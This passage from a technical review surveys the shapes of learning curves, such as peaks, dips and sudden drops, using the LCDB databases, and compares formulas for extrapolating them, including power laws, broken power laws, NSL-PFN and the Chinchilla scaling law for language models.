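Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion unique tokens, which gives a learning curve in U for each recipe.

| Recipe | Estimated best loss, 200 million tokens | Data the standard recipe would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1× |
| Strong regularization | 3.43 | 2.29× |
| Regularized ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17× |

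All three curves had exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 and floors of 1.89 to 1.96. The better recipes lowered the amplitude of the power law but barely changed its exponent, which is almost the same as multiplying the amount of data by a constant. This is encouraging for forecasts, but each curve has only four points, and the points for the two better recipes are themselves extrapolations to infinitely large models or ensembles. Without extrapolation, an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched the standard recipe given 3.75 times as much data.

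The learning curve of a fixed-size model depends on that size. Xu and colleagues trained well-regularized models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million unique tokens. Extra unique text reduced the loss more for large models than for small ones. The usual scaling law, which adds separate terms for model size and data, predicts the same reduction for both. A forecaster who measures the benefit of new text on a small model will therefore underestimate the benefit for a large one.

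## Surveys: how often real learning curves depart from a smooth decline

The experiments so far show that plateaus, peaks and sudden drops can happen, but not how common they are, because researchers usually picked the learner and the data to study one of these shapes. Surveys measure the learning curves of standard learners on many ordinary datasets and count how often each shape appears. Nearly all of these surveys use tabular data, in which each example is a row of a table.

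### Which formula fits best

The first surveys compared formulas for learning curves. Frey and Fisher (1999), in *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law*, fitted power laws to the learning curves of C4.5, a decision-tree method. Brumen, Černezel and Bošnjak (2021) report in *Overview of Machine Learning Process Modelling* that the power law was the best formula on 12 of the 14 datasets.

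A larger study of the same method came to a different conclusion. Brumen, Rozman and colleagues (2014), in *Best-Fit Learning Curve Model for the C4.5 Algorithm*, trained trees on 121 datasets, starting with 50 examples and adding ten at a time. They fitted four formulas, each with a constant term, and kept the 86 datasets on which all four fitted significantly. The exponential was best on 64 of these, the power law on 13, a straight line on 6 and a logarithm on 3.

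The exponential was often best, but by a small margin. Its mean squared error was 0.000616, against 0.000697 for the power law, or typical errors of about 2.5 and 2.6 percentage points. Most of the datasets where it was best were also small. Of the nine datasets with more than 10,000 examples, the exponential was best on four, the power law on three and the logarithm on two. Almost half of the 86 datasets had no more than about 1,000 examples, so their curves covered at most a twentyfold range of training set sizes.

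The 2021 study by Brumen and colleagues found instead that the power law did best overall, both at fitting the curves and at predicting the rest of each curve. It covered decision trees, neural networks, support vector machines and naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic classifier) on 130 datasets. It is unclear why the result changed, because the method had changed too, with larger steps between training set sizes, a single split into training and test data instead of cross-validation, and different statistical tests.

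### How short ranges and averaging bias the verdict

Very different formulas can fit equally well over a short range. The invented classifier from the first worked extrapolation has an error that follows a power law with a floor of 5%. A researcher might measure that error only between 1,000 and 2,000 examples. For this case, the table shows a logarithm and an exponential with a floor, both fitted as closely as possible to the measured errors at the ends of that range.

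| Formula | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law (the true curve) | 25.0% | 21.3% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Exponential | 25.0% | 21.3% | 19.1% | 15.9% |
| Logarithm | 25.0% | 21.6% | 19.1% | 1.6% |

The formulas never differ by more than about 0.3 percentage points within the measured range. With a test set of 500 examples, chance moves each measured error by about 2 points, so which formula fits best depends largely on noise. The logarithm fits early points well because they show little sign of an error floor, but it eventually predicts a negative error. Brumen and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in which the logarithm fitted best on four datasets, but only over the first part of each curve.

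Averaging over many datasets favours the power law. Suppose that the excess error on each dataset is e^(−λn), and that the speed λ varies between datasets according to an exponential distribution with mean μ. The average excess error is then exactly

1/(1 + μn)

For large n, the average excess error follows a power law with exponent 1, although every individual curve is exponential. The power law comes from the few datasets with very small λ, which still have sizeable errors when the others have almost none. If the average λ is μ = 0.01, the average excess error at 10,000 examples is about 1%, while a dataset with λ = μ has an excess error of e^(−100).

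Psychologists have had the same dispute about human practice. Brumen and colleagues cite Heathcote and colleagues, who argued in 2000 that individuals improve exponentially and that the power law appears only in group averages. This is consistent with the 2014 result, which came from fitting one learner's curve separately for each dataset.

Averaging within a single dataset is different from averaging across datasets. In Hutter's model, the error on each feature falls exponentially while the sum of these errors follows a power law, and that sum is what a forecaster wants to predict. An average across datasets, which Viering and Loog call a problem-average curve, doesn't describe any dataset that someone will use, and it can hide departures from a smooth decline. If error peaks at 50 examples on one dataset and 500 on another, the average may show no clear peak.

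### The first large database

*LCDB 1.0* (Mohr, Viering and colleagues, 2023) was the first large database of learning curves that allowed researchers to examine each curve separately. It covers 20 classifiers from the software library scikit-learn on 246 datasets. The training sets start at 16 examples and grow by a factor of about 1.4 at each step. The classifiers ran with their default settings, and each curve is an average over 25 random splits of the data.

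Mohr and colleagues measured departures from a monotone curve by the largest rise in error between two neighbouring training set sizes, and departures from convexity in a similar way, using three neighbouring sizes. Large violations were uncommon, and rarer still when the researchers ignored training sets below 64 or 256 examples. Peaks were rare for most learners. Mohr and colleagues conclude that the large majority of curves are "largely, well-behaved".

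Yan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the first database, call this conclusion premature. The earlier analysis showed that large violations were less common than small ones, but did not estimate how many curves had a statistically significant violation. They also found two faults in the measurements:

- A slow rise could escape notice. If error climbs by half a point at each of eight steps, the largest rise between neighbours is half a point, although the total is four.
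- The convexity measure treated the sizes as evenly spaced. When sizes grow by a factor of 1.4, the middle one of three lies only 41% of the way from the first to the last, so the measure could flag a falling curve that was in fact convex.

The first fault hides violations and the second can create false ones, so the corrected count could have moved in either direction.

### A denser grid and stricter tests

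The new database, LCDB 1.1, covers 32 learners and 265 datasets. Its training set sizes grow by only 9% per step, which makes narrow peaks easier to find. Each curve again has 25 repeats. The main analysis uses the error rate on 72 carefully selected datasets, which exclude very easy problems whose curves are flat from the start.

To test whether a curve is monotone, Yan and colleagues find the two training set sizes between which average error rises most. They then compare the errors at those sizes across the 25 repeats with a paired t-test, which checks whether the rise is larger than chance would explain. Picking the largest of many rises makes a false alarm likely, so they apply a Bonferroni correction, dividing the usual 5% threshold by the number of possible pairs. A curve from 16 to about 9,700 examples has 75 sizes and 2,775 pairs, so a rise counts only if chance would produce it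 less than 0.002% of the time.

The convexity test works the same way with three sizes, and checks whether the middle error lies above the straight line between the other two. A curve has a peak if it fails this test and its error rises significantly from the first size to the middle one, then falls significantly by the third. It has a dip if the error at the last size is significantly higher than at an earlier size.

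The results differ slightly between the preprint and the published paper because Yan and colleagues added four newer learners after the preprint. The table shows the shares without feature scaling and the result of the same tests on the older database.

| Share of curves | LCDB 1.0 | LCDB 1.1, preprint | LCDB 1.1, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not monotone | 5.1% | 11.1% | 9.9% |
| Not convex | 5.7% | 10.3% | 11.5% |
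| Either (ill-behaved) | 8.1% | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Peak | 2.5% | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| Dip | 4.6% | 7.1% | 6.1% |

The denser grid probably explains part of the increase from 8.1%, but the two databases also contain different datasets and learners.

Yan and colleagues allow for up to 5% false positives, so a share near 5% could be noise. The overall share of curves with peaks is no more than 5%, although it is far higher for some learners. The tests seem to produce few false positives. On the 72 datasets, they flagged no curves for gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, and only one curve, as a dip, for single decision trees. A less cautious correction raised the ill-behaved share to 19%. However, the t-test assumes that repeated splits of one dataset are independent, and Viering and Loog point out that they are not, so the true rate of false positives is unknown.

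About 85% of curves passed both tests. Passing means only that the tests found no significant violation, and even a flat curve passes. The percentages also ignore the size of a violation, so a reliable rise of half a point counts as much as a rise of 20 points. The two databases therefore agree better than the dispute suggests, since one paper emphasizes the rarity of large violations and the other the frequency of detectable ones.

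### A few learners cause most of the trouble

The percentage of ill-behaved curves varies greatly between learners, and the table gives it for seven of them. Min-max scaling scales each feature to the range from 0 to 1, and standardisation gives each feature a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

| Learner | All 265 datasets, unscaled | 72 datasets, unscaled | 72 datasets, min-max | 72 datasets, standardised |
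|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.5% | 0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Nearest-mean classifier | 7.9% | 5.6% | 18.1% | 6.9% |
| Ridge classifier | 17.0% | 20.8% | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 27.9% | 29.2% | 19.4% | 6.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% | 48.6% | 48.6% | 51.4% |
| Sigmoid support vector machine | 58.1% | 65.3% | 62.5% | 47.2% |
| TabNet | 74.3% | 72.2% | not tested | not tested |

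The multilayer perceptron is a small standard neural network, and TabNet is a deep network designed for tables. The other three newer learners had far fewer ill-behaved curves. On the 72 datasets, CatBoost (a gradient-boosting method) and TabPFN v2 (a network pretrained for small tables) had none, and RealMLP (a carefully tuned perceptron) had ill-behaved curves on 1.4%.

Linear discriminant analysis inverts a covariance matrix estimated from the data, so, as in linear regression, theory predicts that error peaks where the number of training examples equals the number of features. Yan and colleagues found peaks in 37.5% of its learning curves, close to the predicted number of examples. The true share is probably higher, because the curves start at 16 examples, too late to show the predicted peak for the roughly 15% of the 72 datasets with fewer than 16 features.

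Dips were most common for the sigmoid support vector machine, a classifier that compares inputs using an S-shaped function. They appeared in 57% of its curves. The nearest-mean classifier also dipped on some real datasets, as it does in the artificial problem described earlier. On one dataset of endgame positions from the board game dou shou qi, even ensembles of trees, which are otherwise among the best-behaved learners, got much worse with more data. Nobody has explained most of these cases. Ill-behaved curves appeared on almost all datasets, so a few odd datasets can't account for them.

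Because learners differ so much, the overall share of ill-behaved curves depends heavily on which learners the database includes. TabNet, the sigmoid support vector machine and two forms of discriminant analysis account for about 59% of them. Without these four, the share falls from 14.9% to 7.1%, and for the six tree-based learners alone it is 0.7%. Yan and colleagues could not exactly reproduce the results for one of the four, quadratic discriminant analysis. They say they excluded it, but the figures for individual learners average to 14.9% only if it is included, and to 13.5% if it is left out.

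### Sudden drops and feature scaling

Yan and colleagues found several phase transitions in the multilayer perceptron's learning curves on real datasets, where the error stayed high and then fell abruptly. They knew of no earlier examples on real datasets. They identified the transitions by eye because such drops were infrequent and hard to define, so there is no estimate of how common they are.

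Feature scaling consistently removed the drops. Scaling adds no information about the labels, so the plateau before each drop did not mean that the training set was too small to learn from. Training probably worked badly on unscaled features until there was enough data. TabNet's non-convex curves also came mostly from sudden drops. Yan and colleagues suspect that its default settings suit only large datasets, where it generally performed well.

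Some of the perceptron's peaks were caused by a very small final batch. Neural networks usually train on small batches of examples, and the last batch contains whatever is left over. With batches of 200, a training set of 601 examples leaves one example for the last batch. Such tiny batches disrupted training, so the error peaked at the same few training set sizes on many datasets. Standardising the features removed these peaks too.

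For most other learners, scaling made little difference. Across the learners in the preprint, the share of ill-behaved curves was 14.3% without scaling, 13.5% with min-max scaling and 11.2% with standardisation. The last figure is too low because two naive Bayes learners cannot train on standardised data, and their missing curves count as well-behaved. Without those two learners, the shares are 15.1%, 13.4% and 12.2%.

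The ridge classifier improved greatly with min-max scaling but hardly at all with standardisation, probably because min-max scaling shrinks the features while the default penalty λ stays the same. Smaller features need larger weights, which the penalty suppresses more strongly, and a strong enough penalty removes the peak in linear regression.

### What default settings and short curves leave open

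All these learners ran with default settings at every training set size, although Viering and Loog recommend tuning the settings separately at each size. Tuning would probably remove many of the peaks, as it did for ridge regression and small convolutional networks. It might do little for dips, since tuning the penalty did not help with them in the experiments of Viering and colleagues. Yan and colleagues left this question open because the database had already taken 800,000 hours of processor time.

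The dips are also uncertain because the error might recover beyond the last measurement. In the earlier regression example with 1,000 features, a curve that ended at 990 examples would count as a dip, but a few hundred more examples would show that it was a peak. Longer curves could also reveal new dips.

The correction for multiple tests also makes the categories hard to compare. A test for dips involves fewer comparisons than a test for any rise, so its threshold is less strict. As a result, 8.3% of nearest-neighbour curves are classified as having a dip but only 4.2% as non-monotone, even though every dip includes a rise and so makes a curve non-monotone.

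### Why the share does not apply to large language models

The 14% or 15% figure is the share of ill-behaved curves in one collection of learners and datasets. It is not the probability that a new curve will be ill-behaved, even on tabular data, because that probability depends on the learner. It ranges from almost zero for gradient boosting to more than half for a sigmoid support vector machine. The collection includes no language models, and the share of ill-behaved curves for its neural networks ranges from 0% to 72%.

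Language models also train on billions or trillions of tokens, while most of the database's curves end below 10,000 examples. Developers tune language models carefully and often enlarge the model along with the data, whereas the learners in the database kept their default settings throughout. Several causes of ill-behaved curves in the database, such as unscaled columns, have no direct counterpart in text.

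The survey's percentages are based on the error rate, while scaling laws for language models usually predict the average loss on the next token. A learning curve can be smooth in one measure and have a peak in the other, as in the physical learning network described earlier.

These results don't show that language models have smoother learning curves. Yan and colleagues point out that deep-learning studies measure far fewer training set sizes. If each training set is twice as large as the last, a peak that spans a 20% range of sizes will usually fall between two measurements. Many of these studies also train only once at each size, so they can't use a test that compares repeated runs. A smooth line through five or six such points is therefore weak evidence that there is no peak between them.

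## Tests of extrapolation: which formulas predict larger training sets

A formula can fit every measured point on a learning curve closely and still forecast badly, as the exponential and the logarithm did for the invented classifier. Researchers therefore test a formula by fitting it to errors measured with small training sets and comparing its forecasts with errors measured with larger ones.

### What makes a test fair

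Viering and Loog point out that curve fitting is itself a learning problem. The measured points are the training data, and a formula with many constants can overfit them. They recommend keeping some points out of the fit, as with any other learner.

A test measures extrapolation to larger training sets only if the held-out points lie beyond the fitted ones. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) uses training sets of 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 images per class and predicts each size from the other four. Only the prediction for 400 goes beyond the largest fitted size, and only by a factor of two. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) holds out the runs with the most data or compute, because predicting such runs is the main practical use of a formula. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of robot models, likewise fits formulas to models with up to 2 billion parameters and tests them on models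 with 4 and 8 billion.

A fair test also compares several formulas with a simple baseline, usually the prediction that performance will stay at its last measured value as data is added. Many tests come from the people who proposed the winning formula. For example, *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) compares several scaling laws for repeated text and finds that its own law predicts best, both on left-out runs and on runs with more compute. Such results are more convincing when another group reproduces them.

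Most of the studies below measure the typical gap between the logarithms of the predicted and measured error. A gap of 0.05 means that predictions are typically off by about 5% of the measured error, for example 10.5% when the measured error is 10%. The percentages below are these gaps multiplied by 100.

### The main formulas

In the table, E is the floor, G is the error before any training data, and the other letters are constants to fit. M1 to M4 are four formulas in a 2022 benchmark by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, who proposed M4.

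| Name | Error after n examples | Constants | Early plateau | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POW2, M1 | a·n^(−c) | 2 | no | no |
| POW3, M2 | E + a·n^(−c) | 3 | no | no |
| M3 | a·(1/n + d)^c | 3 | no | no |
| POW4 | E + a·(n + d)^(−c) | 4 | yes | no |
| MMF4 | E + (G − E)·b/(b + n^c) | 4 | yes | no |
| WBL4 | E + (G − E)·e^(−a·n^c) | 4 | yes | no |
| M4 | solves (C − E)/(G − C)^α = b·n^(−c) | 5 | yes | no |
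| Broken power law, k breaks | given below | 3 + 3k | yes | yes |

POW4 delays the power law. While n is much smaller than d, adding examples barely changes n + d, so the curve looks flat on log-log axes. But on linear axes it is steepest at the start, so POW4 can't describe a plateau followed by a sudden drop.

MMF4 (named for Morgan, Mercer and Flodin) starts at G, loses half of its excess error by the point where n^c = b, and then approaches a power law with exponent c. If c is above 1, the curve is flat at first even on linear axes. The formula E + B/(D + n^β) for fine-tuned language models is MMF4 with different letters. WBL4, named after the Weibull distribution, ends in an exponential-like fall instead of a power law, and is a plain exponential when c = 1.

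M4 reduces to the power law with a floor when α = 0 and to MMF4 when α = 1. Papers write M3 in two ways. The version in the table, from the Bayesian study described below, flattens at large n. The other version adds d to n instead of to 1/n, which makes it the same as POW4.

No single formula has been best in every comparison. Viering and Loog report that Gu and colleagues found the power law with a floor best overall for extrapolating the learning curves of decision trees and logistic regression, and that Kolachina and colleagues preferred it in 30 machine translation settings. In the study behind LCDB 1.0, MMF4 and WBL4 outperformed POW4 when fitted to enough points.

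### Why most formulas cannot turn upwards

A smooth curve can turn from falling to rising only where its slope is zero. The slope of the power law is −a·c·n^(−c−1), which is never zero for positive n. Adding a floor doesn't change the slope, and adding a shift d only moves the curve along the n-axis. M1, M2 and M3 therefore either fall everywhere or rise everywhere.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) argues that M4 cannot describe a curve that falls and then rises. Such a curve would reach the same error at two training set sizes, but M4 assigns exactly one size to each value of the error.

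A fit to a curve with a peak or dip therefore has to miss some of the points. Yan and colleagues measured these errors on LCDB 1.1, leaving out flat curves because they are too easy to fit. POW4's mean squared error, averaged on a logarithmic scale, was over ten times larger on non-monotone curves than on monotone ones, so a typical miss was roughly three times as large. The same held for non-convex curves, and MMF4 and WBL4 gave similar results. These errors are all at points inside the fitted range, so they show that the formulas have the wrong shape for these curves but do not measure how badly they forecast.

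### The broken power law

Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula that can bend in either direction. They borrowed it from astrophysics, where smoothly broken power laws are common:

C(n) = E + b·n^(−c_0) · ∏ (1 + (n/d_i)^(1/f_i))^(−c_i·f_i)

The product has one factor for each break. When n is far below d_i, the factor is close to 1. When n is far above d_i, it is close to (n/d_i)^(−c_i), which adds c_i to the exponent. So d_i sets where the break lies, and c_i sets how much the slope changes. The parameter f_i sets how gradual the change is, with small values giving a sharp bend.

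A plateau followed by a fall needs one break, with c_0 = 0 and c_1 above zero. A peak needs two breaks. For example, with c_0 = 0.5, c_1 = −1 and c_2 = 1.5, the excess error falls with exponent 0.5, rises with exponent 0.5 after the first break, and falls with exponent 1 after the second.

Each break adds three constants, so the formula for a peak has nine. Caballero and colleagues note that the formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough breaks, so a good fit is no evidence that the formula is right. To choose the number of breaks, they first fit the formula without the points for the few largest training sets, then pick the number that best predicts those points. They also suggest discarding the smallest training sets if a sharp break separates them from the rest, because those points can be useless for forecasting.

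### Results on the benchmark

The benchmark of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues contains 72 learning curves for image classification and 20 for language. In the image tasks, n is the number of pretraining images, and the error is measured on a new task for which the network gets only a few labelled examples per class.

The broken power law gave the best forecast on 69% of the image tasks, against 14% for M4, and on 75% of the language tasks. These percentages don't reflect the size of the errors. The published errors on the 72 image tasks average about 3.2% for the broken power law and 4.2% for M4, a much narrower lead. On ImageNet, the broken power law had an average error of 0.6%, compared with 1.6% for M4. But on Caltech101, a set of photographs of objects, the broken power law was the worst of the five formulas in five of the six tasks that used one type of network, with errors of 15% to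 21%.

Caballero and colleagues also fitted two double-descent curves from the translation experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues, and their forecasts were close to the held-out points. In another case, the held-out points used more than 100,000 times as much compute as the largest fitted point, so long extrapolations can succeed. But except where Caballero and colleagues state otherwise, the fitted points in each plot include the region around a break. The tests therefore show that the formula can continue a curve past a break it has been fitted to.

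### Predicting a distribution of continuations

The formulas above give one forecast for each training set size, with no indication of how far off it might be. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains a transformer to predict a distribution instead.

The network was trained on 1.6 million artificial curves of three kinds: those that only fall, those that fall with one to three breaks, and those that fall, rise and fall again. Given the first part of each curve, it learned to assign high probability to the values that came next. It can then predict the rest of a real curve in a single step, without any fitting. The mixture of artificial curves is its prior, so the choice of these curves determines which continuations receive high probability.

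Lee and colleagues compared this method, NSL-PFN, with the usual formulas and with LC-PFN, an older network of the same type built for curves of error against training time. The table gives the typical forecast error.

| Method | Images (72 curves) | Language (44) | ColPret (192) | Double descent (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 10.5% | 5.9% | 7.3% | 11.4% |
| M2 | 8.2% | 3.7% | 5.5% | 11.4% |
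| M3 | 6.2% | 3.7% | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| M4 | 4.2% | 2.5% | 4.1% | 9.1% |
| Broken power law | 4.1% | 2.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| LC-PFN | 4.3% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 7.1% |
| NSL-PFN | 2.8% | 1.9% | 2.7% | 3.4% |

(ColPret is a collection of results from large language models. The figure for M2 there leaves out a few failed fits.)

The broken power law halved M4's error on double descent, as expected of a formula that can turn upwards. On ColPret it was the worst method, behind even the plain power law. Its image result also depends on who did the fitting. M4's average error is the same in both papers, but the broken power law's rose from 3.2% in the original fits to 4.1% here. Its constants are hard to estimate, so a user who copies the formula may not get the published accuracy.

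When the error is rising at the last measured points, the broken power law has a weakness: its final segment keeps rising forever. NSL-PFN predicts that the error will eventually fall, though at an uncertain training-set size, because it was trained on artificial curves, and every one with a rise ends in a fall.

This assumption suits double descent but not dipping, where the error never recovers. A network trained on artificial curves predicts well only if those curves resemble real ones. Dips were slightly more common than peaks in LCDB 1.1, so NSL-PFN would probably be too optimistic about some tabular learners. A related study, *Extrapolating Learning Curves*, found that POW4 and MMF4 consistently outperformed LC-PFN on the same database.

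### Flexibility and its cost

Lee and colleagues also trained versions of their network on narrower sets of artificial curves, which shows the benefits and drawbacks of each kind of flexibility.

| Artificial curves used in training | Images | Language | ColPret | Double descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling, no breaks | 3.8% | 1.5% | 3.2% | 7.1% |
| Falling, with breaks | 3.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 5.1% |
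| Falling and rising, with breaks | 2.8% | 1.9% | 2.7% | 3.3% |

Preparing the network for rises in the curve greatly improved its forecasts on double descent but made its forecasts for language about a quarter worse. Lee and colleagues attribute the worse language forecasts to the simplicity of those curves, since a network prepared for peaks allows for continuations that never happen.

A formula with too many constants for the data has the same problem. The broken power law has six constants when it has one break. Caballero and colleagues used it to forecast some results for GPT-3, an early large language model, from only seven model sizes. This worked where repeated runs would differ little. They say many other tasks are too noisy and would need considerably more than seven points, which can be expensive to collect.

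One remedy is to restrict which bends a formula can easily produce. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the broken power law to several quantities at once, such as model size, unique data and training steps. It compares the full formula with versions that lack some of its structure. With enough breaks, all versions can approximate the same surfaces, but the full one has built-in rules, for example about how a shortage of data limits performance and how overfitting sets in.

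When tested on the repeated-data runs that Muennighoff and colleagues had published, the version of the formula with the least structure had a forecast error of 2.0%, and the full formula 0.8%. The effective-data formula from the original study, which cannot describe a loss that rises with more epochs, had an error of 6.2%. Allowing the curve to bend reduced the error, and correct assumptions about where and how it bends cut the remaining error by more than half.

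*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces formulas with a trained network, citing the diversity of scaling behaviour as a major obstacle to extrapolation. As with NSL-PFN, the assumptions then come from the network's training data.

### When the last measured value is enough

Often the forecaster doesn't need the exact error on a large training set, only which of two learners will be better. Kielhöfer (2024), in *Comparing Learning Curve Extrapolation Methods in different Contexts*, tested three ways of answering both questions on 20 learners and 248 datasets from LCDB 1.0:

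- fit MMF4 to the measured points, giving each point twice the weight of the one before
- carry the last measured value forward
- find the four other datasets on which the same learner's early curve looked most similar, and average its later results there

MMF4 predicted exact values better on average than the last measured value did, by up to about 4 percentage points when the measured training sets were small. It did worse on curves where the error rises at first and falls later. An MMF4 curve can't change direction, so if it is fitted only to the rise, it continues rising.

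MMF4 did not help in choosing between two learners. The table, calculated from Kielhöfer's counts, shows how often each method picked the wrong learner for 4,096 examples.

| Largest training set measured | Last value | MMF4 | Similar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| 362 | 15% | 17% | 16% |
| 2,896 | 4% | 5% | 7% |

Carrying the last value forward always predicts that two curves will not cross, which is correct for most pairs. When measurements stopped at 91 examples, about 6,700 of 28,500 pairs later crossed. MMF4 correctly predicted about 2,500 of these crossings but also predicted about 3,500 that did not happen.

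Learning curves from other datasets gave the best predictions when the largest measured training set was less than about a fifth to a tenth of the target size. From a single measurement at 16 examples, they predicted accuracy at 4,096 examples to within about 10 percentage points on average. Results were similar on a large particle-physics dataset. *Learning curve extrapolation techniques across extrapolation settings*, a poster on the same work by Kielhöfer, Mohr and van Rijn, states that MMF4 generally does not outperform the last measured value, which is a fair summary for choosing between learners but not for predicting exact values.

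The result shows that a forecast should beat simply reusing the last observed value before anyone relies on it. It doesn't rule out curve fitting for comparing large networks, because these learners ran with fixed settings on fairly small tables, where most differences between learners appear early.

### Estimating how much data to collect

People who collect data usually want to know how many examples will bring the error down to a given target. This is harder than forecasting the error for a given training set size, because a learning curve flattens near its floor, where a small mistake in the predicted error causes a large mistake in the estimated number of examples.

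In the first worked extrapolation, with a floor of 5% and an exponent of 0.5, the error reaches 6.25% at 256,000 examples and 6.0% at 400,000. This 4% relative reduction takes 56% more data, yet it is about the same size as M4's typical forecast error on the image benchmark. With an exponent of 0.1 and no floor, a 4% reduction would take about 50% more data, and a 10% reduction would take almost three times the original amount.

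Mahmood and colleagues found in 2022 that power laws that extrapolate error well on image tasks can still give poor estimates of how much data is needed. They recommended using a tuned correction factor and collecting data in several rounds, correcting the estimate after each one.

In medicine, researchers often have only a small pilot study. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) reports that extrapolation from pilot data has varied in accuracy, and that adding similar data from elsewhere improved the results. *Sample size determination via learning-type curves* (2023) also uses outside data to make the extrapolation more stable. Its method assumes that expected performance never gets worse with more data, which rules out wild forecasts but also prevents the method from predicting a peak or a dip.

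Jain and colleagues (2023) studied another problem with very small pilots. On log-log axes, the learning curves of image models were bent at a few examples per class and straightened only with more data, so a single power law fitted to the early points forecast badly. They used a piecewise power law, which treats the two ranges separately, and estimated its constants with a method trained on curves from other datasets. As in Kielhöfer's experiments, curves from other datasets provided information about the later curve that the early points lacked.

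### Can data from before a bend reveal it?

In a broken power law, a coming break may leave little evidence at smaller training set sizes. The table shows how much a break that adds 1 to the exponent already lowers the excess error at sizes below the break.

| Size, as a share of the break's position | Gradual break (f = 1) | f = 0.3 | Sharp break (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.01% | practically 0 |
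| 50% | 33% | 2.8% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 47% | 15% | 2.9% |

With a test set of 10,000 examples and an error of 20%, chance alone moves the measured error by about 2% of its value. A sharp break in the learning curve is therefore undetectable until the training sets almost reach it, while a gradual break changes the error measurably much earlier, but analysts must still distinguish that change from a slightly larger exponent.

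To test this limit, Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, using 144 to 1,008 training examples and averaging more than 1,000 runs at each size. The error began to fall much more steeply at around 415 examples, but the formula predicted the rest of the curve accurately only when fitted to points up to at least 720 examples. They then repeated the exercise with noiseless points generated from the fitted formula, equivalent to averaging infinitely many runs. The fit then needed less data beyond this steepening, but it still needed points up to about 415 examples.

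Caballero and colleagues concluded that, if another sharp break lies far enough beyond the largest fitted point, there "does not (currently) exist a way to extrapolate" past it. Their 2026 paper found the same with several quantities at once. Networks had to tell whether four hidden positions out of 40 held an odd or even number of ones. They trained on fresh data at every step and made no visible progress for the first few hundred steps. The later improvement could be forecast accurately, but only from points close enough to each break.

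Lee and colleagues agree, and built the limit into their method. When they split the artificial curves into a known part and a part to predict, they never cut a falling curve that still had a break to come. They argue that otherwise "almost anything could happen" and the forecasts would be too uncertain to be useful. They report that NSL-PFN failed in only one case, a double-descent curve cut off during its first fall, and they consider such cases impossible to predict from the curve alone.

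As a result, the 90% interval that NSL-PFN gives for a falling curve largely leaves out new breaks. It describes uncertainty about how the present trend continues, so it is not good evidence against a later peak.

The regression example with 1,000 features shows why a better formula would not solve this. After 300 examples, the excess error is 0.704 when the noise has standard deviation 0.1 and 0.700 when it has standard deviation 0.01. The two curves differ by less than 1% up to that point, so any method that uses only these measurements has to make nearly the same forecast for both. But at 990 examples, the excess error is 1.00 with the larger noise and 0.02 with the smaller.

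A flat curve is just as ambiguous because the error may have reached its floor or may be about to drop, as Lee and colleagues note. More measurements from the flat stretch won't distinguish the two cases, but other information might, such as the number of features in regression or the training error of a deep network.

Points from before a break can still help a forecast. In some of Caballero and colleagues' examples, the forecast was accurate even though only one fitted point lay beyond the last break. One point cannot determine a slope, so the forecast had to draw on the earlier points as well. But in those examples the curve had already begun to bend, so the fitted points contained some evidence of the break.

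## Forecasting large models from small training runs

Developers of large language models often predict the loss of a large training run from runs that used hundreds of times less compute. They can't see a break in the curve beyond the largest of these smaller runs, so they have to assume there isn't one. The model usually grows along with the data, and many of these forecasts plot loss against compute or model size instead of training set size.

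### One formula for model size and data

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues combined model size and data in one formula, without a floor. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularised a version with a floor in 2022:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Many researchers call this formula the Chinchilla law, after the language model that Hoffmann's team trained. When N is fixed, the formula is an ordinary learning curve in D, with exponent β and a floor of E + A/N^α.

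Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget, a model that is 1% larger gets about 1% less text. The larger model reduces the term A/N^α by α% of its value, and the loss of text raises B/D^β by β% of its value. At the best split these changes cancel, which gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

where C is compute. If α and β are both 0.3, parameters and tokens should grow equally fast, and the excess loss falls with an exponent of only 0.15 in compute. An exponent measured over compute is therefore not comparable with the exponent of a learning curve.

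Kaplan's team (2020) and Hoffmann's team (2022) disagreed about how best to split compute between model size and training text. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) puts the exponent for model size at 0.73 in the 2020 study and 0.50 in the 2022 study. With 100 times the compute, the 2020 exponent gives a model 29 times larger trained on 3.5 times as much text, while the 2022 exponent gives a tenfold increase in both. Developers who followed the 2020 advice trained their models on too little text. According to Lourie and colleagues in *Small-Scale Experiments*, later work traced the disagreement to choices that mainly affect small models, such as which parameters to count, how long to warm up the learning rate and whether to tune settings at each size.

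The fit itself was uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) recovered data points from a figure in the 2022 paper and refitted the same formula. The estimated floor rose from 1.69 to 1.82 and the data exponent from 0.28 to 0.37. With the new exponent, halving the data term would take 6.5 times as much text instead of 12 times.

### Why one pass through fresh text avoids the peak

L(N,D) always falls as N or D grows, so it cannot describe double descent or overfitting. *Practical Scaling Laws* notes that researchers fitted it to single-pass training runs with plentiful data. There are good reasons to expect no interpolation peak under those conditions.

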